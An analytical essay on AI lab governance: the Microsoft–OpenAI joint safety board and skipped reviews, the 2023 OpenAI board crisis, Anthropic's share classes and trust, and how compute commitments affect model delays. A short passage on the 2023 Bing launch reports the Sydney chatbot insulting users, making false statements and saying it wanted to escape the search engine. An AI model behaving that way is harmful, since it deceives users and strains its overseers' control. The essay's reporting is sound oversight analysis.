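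Farrow and Marantz identify the two features that lacked approval. One let users fine-tune GPT-4, which means training it further for a particular task, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. A safety board had good reason to be slow to approve fine-tuning, because further training can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. It is unclear whether the board had rejected these features or had not finished reviewing them. Even so, they are the closest thing on the public record to the board withholding approval.

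A similar dispute arose in 2023, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, an update to GPT-4. Farrow and Marantz found it described in memos that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled for the directors shortly before they dismissed Altman. According to the memos, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the model did not need safety approval, citing the general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon about this on Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

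Murati has since testified under oath in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. In a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth when he told her that the legal department had exempted a new model, and she answered "No" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She also said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", according to a Verge report reprinted by TechYes. The New Yorker, not the reported testimony, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

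This is the best documented of the disputes, because a message from the time matches sworn testimony. Murati now runs a rival AI company, but Kwon's reply doesn't depend on her memory or motives. The evidence doesn't show that Altman knew he was wrong, since he could have misunderstood his lawyer. It also doesn't show that the model skipped its review. TokenFeed, a news digest and a weak source, reports that Murati put the model through the board anyway.

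None of these accounts describes Microsoft asking for an exemption for GPT-4 Turbo or the GPT-4 features. OpenAI had its own reasons to hurry, and a lab without a platform partner might have taken the same shortcuts.

### The launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. In March, minutes after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft first confirmed that the chatbot had been running on an early version of that model for five weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Microsoft had therefore released OpenAI's most capable model to the public before OpenAI did.

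Microsoft says that before the release, its staff and OpenAI's tried to break the underlying model, and a team of specialists then ran many rounds of attacks on the chatbot itself. It says other testers used the chatbot as ordinary people would, to find problems that could arise without an attacker. If Shaw is right, a joint board or its predecessor also approved the release.

OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses and the risks of using the unfinished model in Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. TechYes, reprinting The Verge, adds that OpenAI urged Microsoft to move slowly because reducing such responses might take time, but Microsoft went ahead.

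Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, made false statements and claimed to identify its enemies. The best known was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for him. The worst replies tended to come late in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports. The company then took months to restore longer conversations.

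Microsoft defended itself by saying that some faults appear only in use. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer marketing, as telling the news site Axios that month that no company could perfect a product in a lab and that ordinary people had to try it. This defence has some merit. Microsoft had limited the preview so that it could fix problems before a wider release, and it quickly fixed this one, which had mostly caused embarrassment.

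But Microsoft had already tested Sydney on the public, and users in India had run into similar behaviour in November, about eleven weeks before the launch. Public testing is only useful if someone collects the complaints and acts on them before the next release. Microsoft limited long conversations only after the behaviour had reached the front page of The New York Times.

The launch raises more concern about the board than the India test does, because this time a review apparently took place. Whoever approved the new Bing either had not seen the complaints from India or thought them acceptable. Kokotajlo's account suggests the second, since he said the board knew Bing had been acting strangely.

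OpenAI understood its model's weaknesses and warned Microsoft about them, which is how a partnership ought to help. But either OpenAI's representatives on the board could have blocked the launch and apparently didn't, or the people who knew the model best could only give advice.

### A check that Microsoft avoided, or one that it helped to create?

Critics see the India test as evasion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, treats it as an unapproved test that Altman then kept from his directors. He also argues that it had permanent effects because it put the idea of Sydney into later models' training data. The February launch probably did much more of that, since the press covered it widely. Kokotajlo complained more broadly that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

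A more favourable reading is that without the partnership, there would have been no review requirement to evade. No law in 2021 required anyone to review a language model before release. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to do so anyway, and to give each other their reasoning in writing. OpenAI might have set up its own internal review, but that would not have bound Microsoft.

Both readings are partly right, but the favourable one omits why a joint review was necessary. Without the licence, OpenAI could have kept an unfinished GPT-4 from the public by not releasing it. Once Microsoft had a copy and the right to use it in products, that was no longer enough. The board was largely meant to address this risk, which the licence had created, and it seems to have failed to do so in India. It relied on Microsoft to submit its plans. Microsoft reportedly did not, no account records any penalty, and the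 wider launch followed within three months.

The board was useful as a source of records. Toner could ask for documents because each feature was supposed to have a formal approval, and the documents showed that Altman's assurance was wrong. Murati could check a claimed exemption because the company had a rule that applied to the model unless it was exempted. Under a looser arrangement, in which executives simply talked to each other before a launch, both would have had only Altman's word to rely on.

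If the accounts of it are right, the India test is a case of the partnership weakening safety oversight, because Microsoft gave users access to a model before the required review. There is no equally clear case of the partnership strengthening oversight. No published account describes a launch the board delayed or a safeguard it added. The closest cases are the two GPT-4 features and, if TokenFeed is correct, GPT-4 Turbo.

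That imbalance is probably exaggerated. People leak stories about skipped reviews and seldom about successful ones, especially when the documents belong to two companies with commercial secrets. The board may have improved several models without anyone outside hearing of it. The known failures also did limited harm, and Farrow and Marantz acknowledge that none caused a security crisis. But the companies could correct this impression by publishing even one review in which the board changed a decision, and Microsoft's 2023 description of the process contains no such example.

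### Does the board still exist?

It is unclear whether the board survived the agreements of October 2025 and April 2026. It came up at the trial in May 2026, but only in testimony about 2023. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a system that combines testing by developers, independent third parties and governments, with government tests mandatory before the release of the most advanced models. A board that a developer shares with its largest commercial partner doesn't clearly belong to any of those groups.

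The original reason for a joint review still applies, because Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. But a board made up only of Microsoft and OpenAI would no longer be enough. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, and Amazon is building services on the same models, so the board could clear a model for Azure and have no say over how Amazon uses it.

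## Can an investor overrule the body meant to put safety first?

The joint safety board could object to a launch, but it could not dismiss an executive who ignored it. Only a company's directors can do that, so safety oversight depends heavily on who appoints the directors and whether their decisions last. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI three years earlier, designed a company in which a trust chooses most of the board and the platforms have almost no votes.

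### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive for any reason it thought served the mission, without the consent of Microsoft, which had no seat or vote on the board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

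Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, and talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend. On Sunday night the directors hired Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Fortune (2026) recounts that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees joined the threat, which forced the board to reverse course. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The two new directors were Bret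 Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Microsoft's offer made it much easier for OpenAI's employees to resign together. Normally they would have needed a new employer, a great many computers and the legal right to keep working with the models they had built. Microsoft had the money and the computers, and its licence covered much of OpenAI's technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week, "We are below them, above them, around them." The directors still had all their legal powers, but the company was close to losing all its staff.

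### How much of this was Microsoft's doing?

Nadella had reasons for the offer unrelated to defeating the board. Microsoft's customers had bought products built on OpenAI's models and wanted to know whether those products would keep working. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft would work with Altman and his colleagues wherever they ended up, including at OpenAI. If he had done nothing, other companies would have hired the researchers. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

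The employees also had their own reasons to revolt, including that the directors had given them almost no explanation. The letter's signatories said the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Their protest began before Nadella made his offer, so even without it Altman might have returned, or started a rival company and taken many of them with him.

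Microsoft's offer probably made the threat to leave believable and settled the matter faster, but it is less certain that the offer changed the result. The episode still comes closer than any other in the OpenAI partnership to an investor overruling the directors, because the board reversed its decision two days after Microsoft made the offer.

People also dispute whether the board was defending safety. WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to review the events, found that the old board had acted within its discretion. But OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Mira Murati, who was interim chief executive that weekend, testified that her criticism of Altman was about management.

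Toner, however, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The claimed approvals for GPT-4 described earlier fit that complaint. Directors cannot check whether a model went through its review if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them. So although the crisis did not begin with a dangerous model, it did affect the directors' ability to oversee safety.

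Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has added evidence about how the directors acted. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo arguing for it. He also described a call that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. The merger did not go ahead, but Microsoft could probably have blocked it if the 2019 term giving it that power still applied.

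Microsoft also had some influence over who replaced the directors. Nadella reportedly objected to one candidate for the new board. He had no formal right to refuse anyone, but people trying to end a crisis had good reason to avoid a director their main investor opposed. Musk's legal claims concerned OpenAI's duty to its founding purpose, so a verdict on them could not settle whether Microsoft had overruled the board.

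### A seat without a vote

A week after the agreement on Altman's return, OpenAI gave Microsoft an observer seat on the nonprofit's board. An observer attends meetings and reads confidential papers but cannot vote. If Microsoft had held this seat in November 2023, it would have known about Altman's dismissal beforehand but had no power to stop it.

Even without a vote, a board observer can give an investor useful information. If Microsoft had known a week earlier that the directors were losing confidence in Altman, it could have lobbied them or prepared its offer to the staff in advance. Directors may also speak less freely about slowing a product down when someone from the company that sells it is in the room. An observer can also help safety by hearing about a problem that executives have not passed on. There is no public evidence that Microsoft's observer helped or hindered safety oversight.

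Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It wrote to OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary, though competition authorities were also examining the partnership at the time. News reports had just named Phil Schiller, who oversees Apple's App Store, as Apple's future observer. He never took the seat, because OpenAI decided to have no observers and to hold regular meetings with its partners instead. Apple had not invested in OpenAI, and would have observed the board's discussions in return for putting ChatGPT on its devices.

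When OpenAI converted in October 2025, its nonprofit kept its most important legal power, which is to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On paper, the nonprofit could again dismiss a chief executive against Microsoft's wishes, but the conversion did nothing to stop the staff from leaving in response.

### Who holds votes at Anthropic

Anthropic separates money from votes much more sharply. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share each. This structure took full effect when the company listed its shares in November.

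| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders' ordinary shares | One vote per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
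| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest outside owners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, before extra shares sold at the listing diluted them slightly. Both companies hold Class N shares, and Amazon has fewer votes in an ordinary election than someone who bought one Class A share for $83.

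Google's holding is below its 14.99% cap, but Amazon's is well above the 12% cap that Rijo reports. Amazon's convertible notes became shares as Anthropic went public, and the cap may not count those shares, or Anthropic may have relaxed it. The sources don't explain the difference, and until one of the companies does, the investors' lack of votes is a firmer protection than the caps.

Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Five of the seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. According to Zinner, all seven received Class N shares, so Anthropic raised more money from its suppliers without giving them a say in electing directors.

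The words "except where the law requires one" leave the platforms a little voting power. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on a charter change that would harm that class's rights in particular. Amazon and Google could use such a vote to protect the terms of their own shares, but not to choose a director or approve a model.

Neither Google nor Amazon appears to have had a seat on Anthropic's board before the listing. Court documents that The New York Times obtained in March 2025 showed that Google had no vote, no board seat and no observer seat. Amazon said in 2024 that it would not have a board seat. The exhibits do include an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements usually entitle large shareholders of a private company to financial reports, but these rights usually end when the company lists and has to publish its accounts. A partner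 can also learn a lot as a supplier, for instance from how much computing capacity Anthropic orders and when.

Existing shareholders had to agree to this arrangement. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* describes the company asking them to approve the founders' special share. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, lists the board as it stood in early October. Holders of ordinary shares had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred shares, the type that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. After the listing, the founders' share decides all three seats, so outside investors give up the seat that preferred shareholders had filled.

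### A worked vote

If Amazon and Google wanted to remove a director who kept delaying new models, their options would depend on which seat the director held.

Founders hold 50.1% of the vote for the three Anthropic board seats that shareholders fill, through their Class F shares, and Class A shareholders hold the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but have no votes, so they would have to persuade others. Even if every Class A share were voted their way, including those the founders own, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. Selling more stock to the public does not change these percentages. Anthropic warns buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

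The result is different if the founders disagree. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the Class F share, but if they cannot form one, the share follows the Class A vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If Class A holders voted 60 to 40 for a new director, Class F would split in the same proportion, adding about 30 percentage points to one side and 20 to the other, and the director would win with 60% of the whole vote. Public investors would have decided the election, but Amazon and Google still could not have voted in it.

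A platform that sold its shares could give the buyer votes that the platform itself lacked. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so an investment fund that bought Amazon's stake could vote it. Those votes would matter only if the founders were deadlocked or their special share had lapsed. The special share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. In either case, the fund could help elect three directors, one short of a majority.

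The other four seats belong to the trust. If the director who delays models holds one of them, only the trust can remove that person, and the public and the founders cannot do so through the general vote. According to Zinner, one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trust may have less control over that seat than over the other three.

Investors cannot easily take over the trust either. The existing trustees fill its five places by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. When former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) stated that trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. A platform could lobby the trustees, but it has no vote in choosing them.

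The trust can weaken its own position by leaving seats empty. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found in October that the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. In a tie, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally cast the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to. No investor caused this, and the trustees could have fixed it at any time.

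### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

Before the listing, it was hard to tell who could overrule the trust. Anthropic had announced in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This worried outsiders because Amazon and Google were buying large stakes, and it was unclear whether their shares would count toward that majority. But loops read the charter as giving shareholders no way to override the trust, and as requiring the trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock. Any power to override the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret.

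On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque because nobody had disclosed its terms. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus.

Under the new arrangement, people who work at the company can overrule the trust, and the platforms have no part in the process. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the full filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees take part through Class E, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as a vote on "specified protections". *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) had reported in September that the employees would break ties on some corporate issues.

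A crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic if the four directors chosen by the trust thought Dario Amodei was releasing a model too early and voted to dismiss him. If the other three directors opposed them, the dismissal would still pass by four votes to three. The founders could not reverse it with their 50.1% vote, which does not cover the trust's seats. They could not overrule the trust alone, but they could if the employees backed them.

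In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no vote, so they threatened to leave, and the threat worked because Microsoft was ready to hire them. Anthropic's employees have a legal way to get a similar result without leaving. This arrangement protects the company against investors better than it protects Anthropic's trust against a popular chief executive. To stop a release, the trust would need either the founders or the employees to accept its decision.

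Once the founders' share lapses, they lose the 50.1% vote, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The share could last for decades, because it stays in force as long as three of the seven founders remain. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, but each keeps a say in the founders' share even after giving away nearly all of their ordinary shares.

### Is it wise to shut investors out?

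There is a case for letting somebody overrule a body like the trust. Fortune compares these arrangements with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought with a promise to keep an independent board. The board's political positions led seven US states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. A critic of the deal told Fortune that board members "could do whatever they wanted" and Unilever could not easily remove them. Anthropic's trustees could also make a serious mistake, and the company's founders and employees probably know more about its models than the trustees do.

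The trustees' backgrounds make this objection stronger. In October the chair was Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, and the other members were Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' main task is to choose directors, so they don't need to run tests, but they need to recognise when a technical warning is serious.

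The trustees' formal powers are narrower than the trust's reputation suggests. Popular AI notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the charter in force before the listing, the company had to notify the trust before certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of its shares. That notice would have given the trustees time to act through their directors if the trust had filled its board seats.

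Founder control also has drawbacks for safety, because investors do not always want a company to move faster. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a reprint of a Reuters report, notes that shareholder activists tried for years to raise policy issues at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's shares dominate the vote, and that the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. If Anthropic's founders misjudge a danger, the same control that limits investors' power to hurry them will also limit a worried pension fund's power to correct them.

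Anthropic spreads the founders' power among seven people, so it depends less on one person's judgment than Meta does. But the seven have worked together for years and share a view of what the company is for. Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke, which Rijo found among the exhibits. Those are ordinary shares, so they add to the founders' influence mainly when the Class F share has to follow the Class A vote.

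Shareholders without votes have one legal remedy. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Delaware law lets shareholders whose stake exceeds a fairly low threshold sue if directors fail to do this, and Amazon and Google own far more than that. A suit over a cautious release decision would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested choice. At OpenAI in 2023, investors could not bring such a suit, because the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit alone.

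### What a partner could still withdraw

Anthropic's share structure stops a platform from electing or removing the company's directors, but it cannot make the platform keep providing the resources the company relies on. The situation differs depending on whether a partner withdraws money, staff or computers.

Anthropic is best protected against the loss of money, at least for a year or two. Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only part of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised, and that much of that was computing credit. Anthropic already had enough cash to cover a year of compute commitments, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the listing and private sale. In that sale, Google also paid Anthropic $10 billion that it had previously promised to provide later, on certain conditions. Another $10 billion remains on the original terms,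 which include revenue targets. Google could withhold that sum without creating an emergency for Anthropic.

Computing capacity is harder to replace. Anthropic buys it from several suppliers, so no single one could shut the company down as easily as Microsoft could have shut down OpenAI in 2023. But a company that lost much of its capacity might need many months to replace it, and its customers would notice within hours. The suppliers' contracts also give them rights that their shares do not, including remedies if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. Zinner rightly adds that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

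Anthropic is least protected against losing its staff. Employees who join a competitor forfeit their Class E shares, but those shares have no monetary value, so the only penalty is losing a vote in a company they have left. California, where Anthropic is based, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a rival. Google and Amazon both train their own models and have enough chips for a whole research team.

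Amazon and Google would find it harder than Microsoft did to make a convincing offer to hire a lab's staff, because the reported terms let them sell Claude to customers but do not license them to build on Anthropic's research as Microsoft could build on OpenAI's. Researchers who left would have to start again without Claude's weights. Hiring them would also damage a company in which both platforms own large stakes, so the platforms would normally prefer to keep the team where it is. But if the trust's directors dismissed a founder and most of the staff wanted to follow, the platforms might decide that hiring them was the best way to save part of their investment, and nothing in Anthropic's charter could prevent that.

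## Do money and computing deals make it costlier to delay a model?

Anthropic must pay its suppliers for computers whether or not it has a new model to run on them, and part of Google's investment depends on Anthropic's revenue. Either arrangement could make managers reluctant to delay a model for more tests, even if no partner withdraws support or asks about the release date.

### Why a fixed bill matters

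A lab that rents computers by the hour saves money when it postpones a training run, but a lab with a compute commitment owes the same amount either way. If the committed lab delays, it loses the profit it would have made by launching sooner, and it loses the use of the machines if it can't find other work for them. The payment itself isn't a cost of the delay, because the lab would owe it anyway.

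Delaying a model costs a lab roughly L + (1 − u)P, where L is the profit it loses by launching late, P is the payments that fall due during the delay, and u is the share of the machines' value that it recovers by using them for something else. If the lab rents by the hour instead, the delay costs only about L. The commitment therefore adds about P to the cost if the machines would stand idle, and almost nothing if the lab would keep them busy with other work.

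Anthropic has committed to large and growing payments for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its figures from the 10 November amendment to the company's prospectus. Of the $900.9 billion total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion for October 2027 to the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion. That is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which would nearly cover the first year's payments if Anthropic had no other costs but would fall far short of the average for the later years.

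The terms are a little more flexible than these totals suggest. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver capacity, so it can pay later if a data centre is late, but not if a model is. Rijo found in the exhibits that Anthropic can also pay up to $42 billion of rent on Broadcom's chips with notes instead of cash. This would give a lab short of cash more time to pay, but the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent would become about $1.09 billion after a year.

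### Funding that depends on targets

Google can tie $30 billion of its promised investment in Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic is sure to reach or miss a target, delaying a model by six weeks won't affect the payment. But if it would only just reach the target, a short delay could cost it a whole instalment, giving its managers a reason to launch by a particular day. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether any release has come close to one.

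Missing a target would cost Anthropic less than the size of the instalment suggests. Anthropic must give something in return for Google's investment, and since its listing it can sell shares to other investors instead. The conditional sum has also shrunk because Google bought $10 billion of shares alongside the listing. Such a purchase reduces what remains in a separate financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Even the full $30 billion would be less than a quarter of the cash Anthropic held in September.

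Amazon's conditions are less worrying. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an Amazon credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic can't get that money by releasing a model sooner.

### What six weeks would cost

SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, also rents computers to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors report that SpaceX's prospectus put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion for six weeks. The table compares this with Anthropic's other commitments and its sales.

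| | Yearly rate | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX contract | $15bn | $1.7bn |
| All commitments, year to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $8.1bn |
| All commitments, average from October 2027 to December 2030 | $117bn | $13.5bn |
| Revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $68bn | $7.8bn |

Anthropic would probably waste very little of that $1.7 billion at present, because it has too few computers. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on capacity at short notice, which cost much more than its long-term contracts and helped turn a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. If it postponed a training run, it could use many of the machines to answer customers' requests or run smaller experiments, and might need fewer expensive rentals. Over six weeks, it would waste about $170 million of the SpaceX payments if it recovered 90% of the machines' value, or about $860 million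 if it recovered half.

Either company could cancel the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. Cancelling would not help with a six-week delay, but in a long pause it would limit Anthropic's remaining payments to about $3.7 billion. Cancelling may since have become harder. Kahn reported in October that Anthropic had promised $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Subtracting the commitments to the other three leaves about $120 billion for SpaceX, far more than the original contract would have cost, so the two companies have probably agreed on a larger contract.

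Lost sales could easily cost more than idle machines. If a new model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost about $780 million in sales, not counting customers who moved to a competitor and stayed. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, so their spending can fall quickly.

There are signs that Anthropic has already suffered this kind of loss. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters but grew by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to an impressive competing model from OpenAI. Growth that fast was bound to slow at some point, but managers would still worry about falling behind after such a quarter.

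### The hurried tests of GPT-4o

In spring 2024, some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush their tests of a new model, GPT-4o, so that it could launch in May, three people anonymously told The Washington Post in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. The tests were OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, and testers squeezed them into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

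A member of OpenAI's testing team agreed that the schedule had been tight but said that a week was enough. In April he and the company's leaders had decided that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The leaders were apparently more willing to change the model than the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners, said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more time in future.

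OpenAI's partners had an interest in the launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud at the time, and in June Apple announced that it would put ChatGPT into Siri. But the Post's sources said that OpenAI's own leaders had set the date, and the article describes no request from a partner. Competition explains the timing at least as well, since OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The episode also came more than a year before OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, so a lab can evidently rush its tests without a commitment that large.

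### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of text. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

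Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It kept selling its existing models. The delay applied only to pretraining, and the rest of its research and development continued, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

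Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its listing and less than three weeks after reporting $900.9 billion of commitments, so those commitments did not stop it from delaying a model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have welcomed the caution or concluded that the delay would cost the company very little.

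The second explanation fits the available estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, so it is not neutral about smaller steps, but it welcomed other parts of Amodei's plan.

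One of those parts was a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland expects that keeping to this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

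The two-to-three-day estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic could still use the six weeks well, for example by better protecting its model weights, which would help even if the next model came only slightly later. But because the delay gave up so little progress, it is weak evidence of whether a lab with such large commitments would accept an expensive delay.

### Can a rich lab simply wait?

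Anthropic can afford to delay a model briefly. Its $131.9 billion reserve at the end of September was about sixteen times what it owes on its commitments over six weeks. In December 2025 Amodei said that the company bought capacity on the assumption of low growth, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand was weak. If it still plans this way, it could also keep paying if a model were late.

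Anthropic has also survived an interruption it did not choose. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government took the company's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. It might have grown even faster without the interruption, but the company could still pay its bills.

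A pause of a year or more would be much harder. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's computing costs fell sharply as a share of revenue because sales grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. If sales stalled while the yearly bill rose from $71 billion towards $117 billion, that share would rise again. Anthropic's safety plans would then depend on whether investors were willing to keep paying for computing capacity while the company had no new model to sell.

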